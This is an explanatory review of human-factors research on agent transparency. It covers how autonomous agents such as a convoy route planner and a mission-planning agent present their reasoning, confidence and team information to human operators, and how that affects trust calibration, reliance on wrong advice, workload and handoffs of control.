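# How autonomous agents choose what to tell their operators, and how that affects trust and cooperation

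## Trust, reliance and what the operator can see

An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that analyses a situation and recommends or takes actions with some independence. Its operator is the person who works with it and can accept, reject or override what it does. Researchers use the terms "human-autonomy team" and "human-agent teaming" when people and agents do interdependent work towards a shared goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies of such teams, gives two reasons why people stay in charge. The first is that someone must be legally and ethically accountable for decisions in fields such as healthcare and aviation. The second is that agents still fail on inputs unlike their training data, or in situations that call for context a person has and the agent lacks.

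An operator in that position spends much of the time judging advice and can rarely redo the analysis behind it. The operator judges the advice largely from the display, which cannot show everything.

### A convoy and its route planner

An experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory shows how little room there can be. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked sixty people, with an average age of 21, to lead a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. An agent called RoboLeader planned the routes. When the convoy came near a possible hazard, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the operator either accepted it or kept to the original road. Each mission lasted about half an hour and included six suggestions, of which four were right and two were wrong. Operators could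 identify the wrong ones using information in messages from their commander.

The operator had seven windows to watch: a map, four camera feeds, a text feed from RoboLeader and another from command. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Command also asked the operator 18 questions in each mission. Meanwhile, the operator had to search the camera feeds for hostile figures among civilians and friendly soldiers. When RoboLeader made a suggestion, the operator had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, after which the simulation paused until the operator decided.

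RoboLeader can collect information from the other vehicles, make tactical decisions and issue waypoints. If it had printed all of that, the text would have competed for the operator's attention with the messages and camera feeds needed to check it. An agent like this needs an information filter, a rule that determines which information the operator sees and which the agent withholds or provides only on request.

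Wright and colleagues compared three filters, with twenty operators on each. The first showed only RoboLeader's recommendation. The second added the reason, such as a potential bomb on the road, and the third also added how many hours ago the report had come in. Six of RoboLeader's suggestions over three missions were wrong, and operators using the first filter accepted an average of 3.25 of them. Adding the reason cut that average by about two thirds, to 1.14, but adding the age of the report raised it again to 2.65.

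The researchers think operators deferred to the agent because the age of the report made the advice ambiguous. This is plausible, but they did not measure ambiguity directly. In their second experiment, where the map also marked events on the proposed detour, the agent's reasons had little effect on how often operators accepted bad advice. Later work provides clearer evidence that giving reasons helps than that giving too much information does harm. A 2023 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, left out a low-detail display because such displays had consistently led to poor outcomes. In 2024 *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reported that, when an aid was right 75% of the time, a fuller account of its reasoning and expected results helped operators use its advice accurately, but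 a statement of its confidence did not.

Transparency here means how much usable information an interface gives about the agent's aims, reasoning, performance and expected results. Wright and colleagues note that some researchers treat transparency as a property of the system, while others treat it as the operator's understanding of the system. The US National Academies' definition, cited in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, is closer to the second view and includes the phrase "real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". The difference matters because an interface can display a lot of information without helping the operator understand the agent.

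### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on whether operators use advice well goes back to a sentence in Bonnie Muir's *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987). *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes her as saying that a human supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust". This means setting trust at a level that corresponds to the machine's trustworthiness, which is its actual capacity to do what the operator needs, and then using the machine accordingly. An operator whose trust is well calibrated can still fail to act on it.

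Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, made that gap explicit. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, here accepting the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the agent, and circumstances determine whether the operator acts on that intention. Operators may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because switching it on takes more time or effort than they can spare. They may also rely on a system without trusting it much. Wright and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong acceptances when RoboLeader gave no reasons were due to high workload (the mental effort that a task and its displays demand of the operator), and not necessarily to a high opinion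 of the agent.

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the agent's performance, both overall and case by case. Overtrust is more trust than the agent's performance warrants, and it leads operators to accept the agent's errors. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting or neglecting an agent that would have improved the result, as when paper mill operators refused automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Many papers use the older terms misuse and disuse for the behaviour. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for instance, defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

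### Average reliability and the single case

An operator who must accept or reject one recommendation at a time needs to know more than the agent's overall success rate, although Muir's wording could suggest that matching trust to that rate is enough. Cancro and colleagues point out that an agent that scored 99% in testing is wrong once in a hundred cases, and that the operator cannot tell from the score whether the current case is that one. Nor can the operator tell from the score whether the current case resembles those in the test.

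Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The operator accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the pair scores 75 plus 5, or 80, the same as the agent would have scored alone. The rate of overreliance, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepted, is 15 of 20, or 75%. The rate of underreliance, the share of right advice that the operator rejected, is 5 of 80, or 6.25%.

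The table sets this operator beside three others who work with the same agent.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Pair right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator above | 75 | 15 | 75% | 6.25% | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts 80% of cases at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 (expected) |
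| Accepts 80% of cases with some discernment | 75 | 5 | 25% | 6.25% | 90 |

The last two operators both accept 80 recommendations in 100, which matches the agent's average reliability, but one does much worse than the agent alone and the other much better. When there are two possible answers, the pair's score equals the agent's score, minus the right answers that the operator rejected, plus the wrong ones that the operator rejected. Supervision therefore improves the score only when the operator rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Improving the score is harder with three routes to choose from, because an operator who rejects a bad route must also find the good one. An operator who knows the agent's success rate and nothing else about the case can do no better than to accept every recommendation.

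This complicates the usual definition of calibrated trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe it as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance, which shows in the absence of both misuse and disuse. But trust can match a system's average performance exactly and still lead to misuse or disuse, as the third operator shows. Lee and See had earlier defined terms for what this definition leaves out. Trust has good resolution when differences in the agent's capability produce comparable differences in trust. It has functional specificity when the operator trusts one function of the agent more than another, say its road maps more than its threat reports, and temporal specificity when trust rises and falls with the agent's capability from one moment to the next. The fourth operator's trust has some of each.

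To judge when to rely on an agent, an operator needs information about the particular case, and much of it has to come from the agent. Cancro and colleagues trace the difficulty to the agent having to supply cues that its own output is wrong, even when it has not detected an error. They recommend information that reveals a mismatch between the current case and the agent's training data, since such a mismatch may be detectable when the error itself is not.

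### How researchers measure trust and performance

Experimenters usually measure trust by asking operators about it. After the third mission, Wright and colleagues had their operators rate twenty statements from 1 to 7, twelve about trust, such as "I can trust the RoboLeader system", and eight about ease of use. A single questionnaire after an hour and a half of driving can measure an operator's general opinion of the agent, but not whether the operator trusted RoboLeader less on the six occasions when it was wrong.

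Researchers measure reliance by counting acceptances and rejections separately for right and wrong advice, as in the example above. Some also record whether operators check the advice or explore alternatives before they agree, according to the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. An overall acceptance rate is easier to collect, but it doesn't separate right advice from wrong, which is the most important distinction.

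The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They then compare these factors in pairs, choosing which contributed more to their workload, and their choices determine how much each rating counts in the overall score. Experimenters often add response times or eye tracking. These measures do not always agree. In the convoy experiment, the overall NASA-TLX score and pupil size fell slightly as RoboLeader gave more detail, though not by a statistically significant amount, while effort ratings rose.

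Response time is especially hard to interpret by itself, because a fast answer may come from an operator who has understood the situation or from one who has stopped looking. Only the accuracy of the answer helps to tell the two apart. Wright and colleagues treat a quick decision in one place as a possible sign of complacency and in another as a sign of good performance. Their operators accepted wrong advice least often under one filter, but when they did accept it, they decided faster under that filter than under any other (in 6.1 seconds, against about 8).

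Joint performance is how well the operator and agent do together, as opposed to alone. The convoy experiment measured it as the number of correct decisions out of 18. An operator who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12, so that is the benchmark for the agent. No group chose routes without RoboLeader, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent's advice improved or worsened operators' decisions.

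A rise in reported trust does not by itself show that a display has improved. In the convoy results, operators reported the most trust in RoboLeader under the first and third filters, where they accepted the most bad advice, and the least under the second, where they performed best. RoboLeader was right equally often in all three conditions, so the wording of its messages raised trust without any increase in reliability. Higher trust is an improvement only where operators trusted too little to begin with, and a questionnaire cannot establish that without a record of what advice they accepted and whether it was right.

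A person's general inclination to trust machines is no better a guide. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One would expect the opposite. In the first of their two experiments, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no significant relation between scores on an updated version of the scale and the number of bad suggestions that operators rejected.

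### Filtering and dialogue management

The three versions of RoboLeader differed only in what their messages contained. In every version, the agent sent a message when the convoy approached a hazard, waited 15 seconds for an acknowledgement, offered the operator a choice between two replies and, if no acknowledgement came, kept the convoy on its original road. In a more elaborate system, these steps would be handled by a dialogue manager, the component that tracks an exchange between agent and operator and controls who communicates next, when and about what. The information filter only chooses the content. The convoy experiment varied the filter and kept the dialogue fixed, so the differences in wrong acceptances can be attributed to content.

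Cancro and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify the information that accompanies an agent's advice. They separate its content from its timing and interactivity, and treat its form (text, numbers or graphics) as a further category. The information may come before the agent acts, together with a recommendation, or afterwards in answer to a question. It is interactive if the operator can probe it, for example by altering an input to see what changes. The filter handles content, and the dialogue manager handles timing and interactivity.

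In practice, an agent's filter and its explanations limit each other's effects. A filter that withholds the age of a report does less damage if the operator can ask for it, and a good explanation is of little use if the convoy has already taken the turning. Neither the filter nor the explanation needs to be intelligent. The experimenters fixed the wording of RoboLeader's messages in advance, and this was enough to change how often people accepted its mistakes.

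## Showing the agent's analysis

RoboLeader's messages gave operators the reason for a detour and, in one version, the age of the report it was based on. A route planner could also show its goal, its forecast for each road, an estimate of how likely that forecast is to be right, and a record of earlier missions. A designer with room for a line or two of text has to choose among these. The experiments give limited help with that choice because many of them changed several kinds of information at once.

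### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from what the operator needs to understand. It builds on the work of Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The paper matches information about the agent to each of these.

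Level 1 of their model covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the consequences the agent expects, the chance of success and any uncertainty about either. In the convoy, RoboLeader might report at level 1 that it is heading for the next checkpoint and proposes the northern road. At level 2, it would add that a bomb has been reported on the main road and that the uncrewed ground vehicle cannot cross the fields in between. At level 3, it would add that the northern road will take about nine minutes longer, give or take five, because nobody has reported on its traffic.

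Each of Endsley's levels depends on the one before it, since people cannot project the future of something they have not noticed. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of information about an agent to build on each other. An operator with very little time may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected result, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

They also say that more transparency need not mean more trust. If a display shows that an agent is unreliable, the operator ought to trust it less. They expect transparency to improve the operator's decisions, which they sort into five outcomes. When the advice is right, the operator can accept it or mistakenly override it. When the advice is wrong, the operator can accept it, override it and choose well, or override it and choose something else that is also wrong. Several of the experiments below cannot produce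 that last outcome because they offer only two options, one of which is right.

Chen and colleagues also expect the operator's workload to rise, because there is more information to read. A projection can offset part of this increase if it saves the operator a calculation.

### Seven kinds of content

The three levels are broad. "Reasoning" could mean a one-line reason, a list of weighted inputs or a full decision tree, and an operator might use each of them differently. Cancro and colleagues divide content more finely, into seven kinds drawn from research on automation, robots, recommender systems and explainable AI.

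One recommendation can show how they differ. Suppose RoboLeader recommends the northern road because of a four-hour-old report of a bomb on the main road. Engineers removed the bomb an hour ago, and command has told the operator, but the news has not reached RoboLeader. The recommendation is wrong, and the operator knows enough to see that. The messages in the table are invented.

| Content | Message about the northern road | Use to an operator who knows that the bomb is gone |
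|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | "The closest past mission also had a bomb report on the main road. That convoy took the detour and arrived safely." | Some, if the operator notices that the match depends on the bomb |
| Sensitivity | "Without the bomb report, the recommendation would be the main road." | High: it gives the right answer outright |
| Influence of inputs | "The bomb report counted most, followed by road width and traffic." | High: the main input is out of date |
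| Confidence | "The northern road is 85% likely to be the safer one." | None |
| Past performance | "In similar conditions, 8 out of 10 recommended detours were right." | None |
| Uncertainty | "Few training missions combined a bomb report with fog." | A reason to check, but no hint of what to check |
| Rationale | "Taking the northern road because of a reported bomb on the main road." | High: the reason no longer holds |

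The messages that reveal the mistake all link the recommendation to the bomb, which the operator knows about. The confidence figure cannot reveal the mistake because RoboLeader calculated it as if the bomb were still there. The past-performance figure cannot either, because it is an average over other missions and does not depend on whether the bomb is there.

The result changes if the mistake involves something the operator has no information about. Suppose the bomb is real, but RoboLeader learned to judge roads from missions in open country, and the northern road runs through a crowded town. The rationale is now true, and it would probably persuade the operator to take a bad road. A warning that the northern road is unlike the roads in the training data would be much more useful, if the agent can detect the difference.

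Cancro and colleagues favour uncertainty content because it can reveal such a mismatch, and sensitivity content because it can reveal a false assumption in the agent's model of the world. They based this recommendation on the usual causes of agents' errors and did not test it on operators.

Their distinctions also help separate terms that are easily confused. Confidence is the agent's estimate that something will happen or that its answer is right in this case. Past performance is its success rate over many cases. Uncertainty is how much the agent does not know. Some uncertainty comes from chance in the situation, such as whether the fog will lift, and more data would not remove it. The rest comes from the agent's limited data or knowledge. An agent can be highly confident despite great uncertainty of this second kind, and Cancro and colleagues advise treating high confidence as useless when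 the input is probably unlike anything in the training data.

Confidence is the easiest of the seven to act on, but the number can mislead an operator who does not know what it measures. "85%" might be the chance that the northern road is safer than the main road, or the chance that the convoy will get through. If both roads are dangerous, the first chance could be high and the second low.

Most of this content fits the Army model. Rationale, influence and sensitivity belong with reasoning at level 2, and confidence and uncertainty belong with projected results at level 3. Similar cases and past performance have no obvious place in the model, although Chen and colleagues cite John Lee's proposal that operators be able to see an agent's history.

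### Choosing between plan A and plan B

The Army laboratory's main tests of its model used a simulated coastal base. In the full system, an operator defends the base with aerial, ground and naval vehicles. The operator sets an objective, such as investigating a boat near the shore, and a planning agent selects vehicles and sensors and works out routes. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, note that the agent's internal processing stays opaque to the operator. The operator can see how the options compare on measures such as fuel consumption and time to target, and transparency in this sense does not require reading the algorithm.

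Mercado and colleagues published the first experiment in 2016 as *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played the operator, using a simplified version of the interface. For every mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the agent's plans, the next added its reasoning, and the highest added projected results and their uncertainty.

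During the missions, participants received alerts with further information. According to Barnes and colleagues, this information favoured plan A in 63% of missions (five in eight) and plan B in the rest. A participant who always took plan A, the agent's first choice, would therefore have been right 63% of the time. To do better, a participant had to recognise when the alerts made plan B the right choice.

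With the two fuller displays, participants more often accepted plan A when it was right and more often rejected it when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues' model predicts this result, which is stronger evidence for transparency than a rise in acceptance alone would be. Participants reported more trust only with the fullest display.

Contrary to expectations, neither workload nor response time increased as the display showed more information, whereas Helldin had found such increases in 2014. The simplified missions may have helped, since each required only a choice between two plans. Unlike the convoy operators, participants did not also have to watch camera feeds for hostile figures.

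The fullest display added projected results and uncertainty together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Stowers and colleagues tried to separate them in a follow-on study, also from 2016. Their simplest display included the agent's reasoning, a second added projections, and a third added uncertainty to the projections. Adding uncertainty improved performance overall. Barnes and colleagues describe the gain as most evident in correct rejections of plan A, but correct acceptances followed the same trend, so the results don't justify concluding that uncertainty mainly helps people to reject. Reported trust did not rise significantly this time. Chen and colleagues had said that people could decide better without trusting the agent more.

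Showing uncertainty helped less in experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. In one experiment, showing the robot's reasoning raised trust, but adding predictions with their uncertainty did not raise it further. In a second, predictions improved trust and situation awareness, but adding uncertainty brought no extra benefit. Barnes and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which settings and display formats make uncertainty worth showing. The results may differ because participants at the simulated base could act on the agent's uncertainty by choosing plan B. The squad robot responds to events by itself and often has to do so quickly, so a teammate can do less with the same information.

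These early results come from a few experiments, all within the research programme that produced the model. DST Group, the Australian defence department's research organisation, listed five experiments that had varied the level of transparency, all from 2015 and 2016: two on plans A and B, one on the squad robot and two with RoboLeader. The later evidence is broader. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reported gains in situation awareness and performance without a matching rise in workload. The 2024 experiment *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also supports the main result from the simulated base.

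### Why the convoy's second experiment differed

In the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, operators on average accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the agent's reasons, but more again when they also saw the age of the report. Individuals differed widely. Seventeen of the sixty operators never accepted a wrong suggestion, and fifteen of those had seen the agent's reasons. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those had seen only the recommendation.

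Scores for all eighteen decisions showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Operators chose correctly 14.1 times on average when they saw only the recommendation, 15.7 times when they also saw the reason, and 14.7 times when they saw both the reason and the age. The improvement from adding the reason narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop from adding the age could easily have been due to chance. Operators who saw the reason without the age rejected slightly more of the right suggestions, 1.1 out of 12 compared with 0.85 and 0.75 in the other two groups, but that difference wasn't significant either. The reduction in wrong acceptances is the experiment's best-supported result.

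Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much detail would overload operators, and they took the renewed rise in wrong acceptances as a sign that this was beginning to happen. Their other measurements do not fit this explanation well. During each mission, command asked questions that tested what operators had noticed, what they understood and what they expected to happen next. Operators who saw the age of the report scored highest on what they had noticed, significantly above those who saw only the reason. Expectations of what would happen next also became more accurate as the messages included more information. The operators who saw the report's age also gave the lowest ratings for time pressure and frustration, although neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

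So the operators with the most detail seem to have had a better picture of their surroundings and felt less hurried, yet they still accepted more bad advice. Overload should have made their picture worse or made them feel more hurried. The researchers' other explanation, that the age made the advice ambiguous, is easier to defend. Operators could not tell from "four hours ago" whether a bomb was still there, and the message gave no rule for judging when a report was too old. Operators who saw the age also gave RoboLeader the highest trust ratings, at 61.6 out of 84, compared with 54.4 for those who saw the reason alone. The time stamp may have made the agent look careful, which could also explain why they accepted more bad advice. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from ambiguity.

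In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the convoy's own route, so operators had to trust that the suggested detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map marked possible hazards on both roads, and the agent's reasons made little difference.

Most likely, operators could now get from the map what they had previously needed the reasons for. When the map showed hazards on only one road, operators could learn from a reason which hazard RoboLeader's suggestion was based on, then look for a message from command about it. When it showed hazards on both roads, they could compare the roads themselves. Operators rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions in the second experiment, regardless of how much of its reasoning they were shown, and this probably left fewer mistakes for an explanation to prevent.

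Differences between people also mattered more in the second experiment, affecting performance, trust and situation awareness. When everyone has enough information to decide, the result may depend more on how well each person reads a map or divides attention. The age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, this time with shorter decision times and poorer performance, which gives some support to the first experiment's finding about ambiguous detail. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than those within each one, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two maps within a single study.

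If this account is right, a designer cannot tell from an explanation alone how much it will help. The message "potential bomb on the road" was valuable to an operator with half a map but nearly redundant to one with a whole map.

### Confidence displays

Two well-known studies both appear to show that displaying an aid's confidence helps. In *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated reading of its confidence. Pilots with the updated reading had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response when the first one was not working.

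*Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared a confidence display with an explanation and found that only the confidence display seemed to affect people's trust. This appears to agree with McGuirl and Sarter's result, but Cancro and colleagues point out that the two papers use "confidence" for different things. McGuirl and Sarter's display showed how closely the current case matched the aid's training data, while Zhang and colleagues' display showed how often the system was right in cases like the current one. Cancro and colleagues classify the first as uncertainty content and the second as past performance.

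Zhang and colleagues also found that better-calibrated trust was not enough to make the joint decisions more accurate. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It reports 96% confidence on half of them and 64% on the other half, and both figures are accurate, so it gets 48 right in the first half and 32 in the second. An operator who sees these figures can tell which answers are less reliable. But an answer with 64% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the confidence figure alone gives the operator no reason to reject it.

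The operator might instead answer the 50 doubtful questions unaided. An operator who is 70% accurate on them gets 35 right, and the pair scores 83, three more than the agent alone. An operator who is 60% accurate gets 30 right, and the pair scores 78, two fewer than the agent alone. The confidence display and the operator's understanding of the agent are the same in both cases, so whether the display helps depends on how well the operator answers the questions where the agent is weak.

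For yes-or-no questions, then, an accurate confidence figure works best as guidance on where to look harder, but it does not supply the fact that would overturn the advice. This may be partly why, in 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no benefit from a statement of confidence. Pilots using the icing display had an advantage because it kept changing while they could see how the aircraft was responding, which gave them a second source of information and time to act on it.

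### A robot that leaves the planned route

Agents do not always wait for approval, so they may have to explain something they are already doing. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Journey or the Destination*. Each of their 82 participants followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission, in which the pair had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies. The robot chose the route, and the participant counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

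Before the mission, participants watched a video of the planned route and learned that they had to follow it strictly because it had been agreed with the helicopter pilot. In a training mission, the robot followed the route over a bridge. In the main mission, it turned off towards the river. It did so silently for half the participants, while for the others it gave spoken updates throughout and explained that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

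The explanation had a large effect on trust. Participants rated the robot's ability, goodwill and integrity on a seven-point scale at four moments in the main mission. Ratings fell sharply after the silent turn but stayed about the same after the explained turn, and the gap between the groups was 1.2 points. Participants who heard the updates did not report a higher workload.

Kox and colleagues also varied how the mission ended. Half the participants learned that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. The others learned that the riverbed had not dried fully, quicksand had formed and the mission had failed. Final trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The researchers had expected an explanation to soften the effect of failure, but it did not significantly change that effect. Participants ended up trusting a silent robot that succeeded about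 as much as one that had explained itself and failed.

The explanation and the mission's result therefore each mattered independently. But the talkative robot gave regular updates as well as an explanation, so the explanation may not be the only cause of the benefit. The groups also rated the robot's goodwill differently before anyone had learned the mission's result, which makes the measured effect of the result a little less certain.

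The experiment is harder to interpret as evidence of calibrated trust. Before the outcome was known, participants in both explained conditions had heard the same message, and their trust held up equally well. The message was true in one condition, but in the other the river had not dried fully and the robot was leading them into quicksand. The explanation therefore reduced suspicion of the robot's decision whether or not the suspicion was warranted. Participants could not check the message because they could not see the river when the robot turned. They also could not reject the route, so the study measured trust but cannot show what an operator with a veto would have done.

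### Helping operators reject wrong advice

An explanation that operators cannot check may mainly make them more likely to accept the agent's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were favourable and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's answers than either they or the system did alone. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

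This looks like the reverse of the convoy result, where reasons made operators more critical. A likely cause is that only the convoy operators had separate information to check the explanation against. They received messages from command about whether a hazard was still there, and they could tell from RoboLeader's reason which message to look for. Bansal and colleagues' participants had only the review or question that the system had also used, and the explanation gave them an argument for the system's answer. The studies differ in many other ways, including time pressure and the format of the explanations, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

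The simulated base fits the same pattern. The alerts supplied the facts that made plan B better in three missions out of eight, and seeing the agent's reasoning let participants compare it with those facts. Barnes and colleagues also describe preliminary results from a simulation that Ning Wang and colleagues reported in 2016, in which a robot explained its decisions in text. Participants who understood the basis of a decision were less likely to follow the robot when it was wrong and made better use of a robot with low ability.

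The evidence best supports showing a short reason that refers to something the operator can verify, such as a named hazard on a named road. There is also reasonable support for showing projected results when the operator is choosing between plans. Uncertainty is worth showing if the operator can respond by checking further or taking another option. A general success rate does not help the operator decide which recommendations to accept. Detail that the operator cannot interpret, such as the age of a report given without explanation, may do harm, although the evidence comes mostly from one group's experiments with one agent.

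Sensitivity content might do better than any of these. A message such as "without the bomb report, the recommendation would be the main road" shows the operator which fact to check and gives the right answer if that fact is false. Yet this was among the rarest kinds of content in the literature Cancro and colleagues surveyed in 2022. They list only two papers that used it, compared with ten that showed the influence of inputs.

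## Showing the team's performance and how the work is shared

In the invented northern road case, RoboLeader recommended a detour because it never received the news that engineers had removed the bomb. An explanation of its reasoning could have exposed the mistake. The display could also have exposed it by showing information about the team, in this case that one member, RoboLeader, had not received command's last message.

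Operators can also use information about how well the team has done so far, who has which task, what each member is about to do, when control passes from one to the other, and what the agent has concluded about the operator.

### What team members need to share

The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc used the term "common frame of reference" for the knowledge that cooperating people and machines share. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes it as a shared picture of the outside situation, of the team, and of the other members as resources. Hoc placed maintaining it at the planning level, where members agree on a goal, a plan and a division of tasks. At the level below, they deal with interference as it arises, such as when two members need the same vehicle. Over a longer time, they develop a common code for communicating, and models of themselves and each other.

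In 2013 Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divided what a robot communicates to people into two kinds of information. The first is about the robot itself and covers its purpose, tasks, analysis and surroundings. The three-level transparency model deals almost entirely with this kind. The second is about the robot's understanding of the people it works with, and covers the operator's state and how the team has divided the work.

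The table gives one possible display for each element, with invented messages from the convoy. The placing in the last two columns is approximate.

| Example display | Part of Hoc's frame | Part of Lyons's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "RoboLeader's aim: keep the convoy away from reported hazards." | Roles | Robot's purpose |
| "Ground vehicle turns north in 40 seconds." | State of team members | Robot's tasks |
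| "The bomb report counts for more than the longer drive." | State of team members | Robot's analysis |
| "Fog on the northern road." | Outside situation | Robot's surroundings |
| "RoboLeader has not received command's message of 14:10." | State of team members | Robot's surroundings |
| "Routes: RoboLeader. Camera feeds: you." | Roles | Division of work |
| "You take over the ground vehicle in 10 seconds." | Roles | Division of work |
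| "Your estimated workload: high." | State of team members | Operator's state |

Lyons's scheme can include the tasks a robot has already carried out, but results that the operator and robot achieved together do not fit well on either of its two sides. Joint results are also the hardest of these items to display fairly.

### Who holds which task

When team members cannot see each other's commitments, they duplicate work. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey counted how often this happened in an experiment first reported in 2009. Ten teams of three ran a simulated search and rescue mission, and each person controlled three uncrewed vehicles. Sixteen unknown contacts appeared on the map in each session. The team had to send a scouting vehicle to identify each one, and then a vehicle to drop aid or neutralise a threat.

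In one arrangement, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type, so one person did all the scouting. In the other, each operator had one vehicle of each type and could take any contact. Operators had to press a button to see where their colleagues' vehicles were, and they settled conflicts in a chat window.

Teams with mixed vehicles assigned two vehicles to the same contact 16.65 times on average, compared with 9.75 for specialised teams. Two operators with mixed vehicles also tried to work on the same contact 3.4 times on average, which never happened in the specialised teams. Gao and colleagues report that specialised teams dealt with contacts faster overall, while mixed teams coped better when contacts came in bursts. The test statistics for speed do not match the reported significance levels, so the counts of duplicated work are safer to rely on.

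When roles are fixed, team members know who will respond to a task without needing a display, but if anyone can take any task, they need another way to find out. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave operators tools for sharing information, and duplicated assignments fell, performance improved and workload dropped. However, all the sharing was between people. An agent could avoid duplicates by checking a list of claimed tasks, but the operator would still need to know which tasks the agent had not taken.

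Showing everything a teammate sees is a poor solution. Gao and colleagues cite work by Bolstad and Endsley (2000) in which a simplified shared display improved team performance, while full copies of the other members' displays reduced it and raised workload.

The need for this information also varies with how much one team member's work depends on the other's. Verhagen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes an experiment with a simulated rescue robot that sometimes could not act without human help. Heavy dependence on the human lowered trust, reliance and team performance, and raised workload and situation awareness. Under heavy dependence, people were more aware of the situation when the robot explained its behaviour than when it shared nothing, but disclosing what it was doing without explaining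 it did not raise their awareness.

### When control passes

A display of roles has to stay current when a task passes between the human and the agent, and there may be little time for this. According to Rauffet, the driver of a car that drives itself under some conditions has about ten seconds to take over when the car meets missing lane markings or heavy weather. The driver may be reading or watching a film by then.

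The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested handoffs with 24 army aviators who averaged almost 2,600 flight hours. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had them do four tasks at once on a computer: respond to warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on target with a joystick, and manage fuel levels. An agent could take over any of the four. It performed at a set level of about 80%, slightly better than a novice, so handing over everything was not the best strategy.

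The agent decided when to help by estimating the pilot's workload from a model of how much each combination of tasks demands, without using any measurements of the pilot. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the agent moved to take a task, and when it fell below a lower one, the agent moved to give a task back.

Vogl and colleagues had every pilot work under all four combinations of two displays and two kinds of handoff. In half the ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds and let the pilot adjust, within limits, how the agent made its decisions. In the other half, the pilot had only a row of switches. Handoffs were either voluntary or forced. In a voluntary handoff, the agent turned a switch red to suggest taking a task or green to suggest returning it, and the pilot decided. In a forced handoff, the agent made the change and the pilot could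 not refuse or reverse it.

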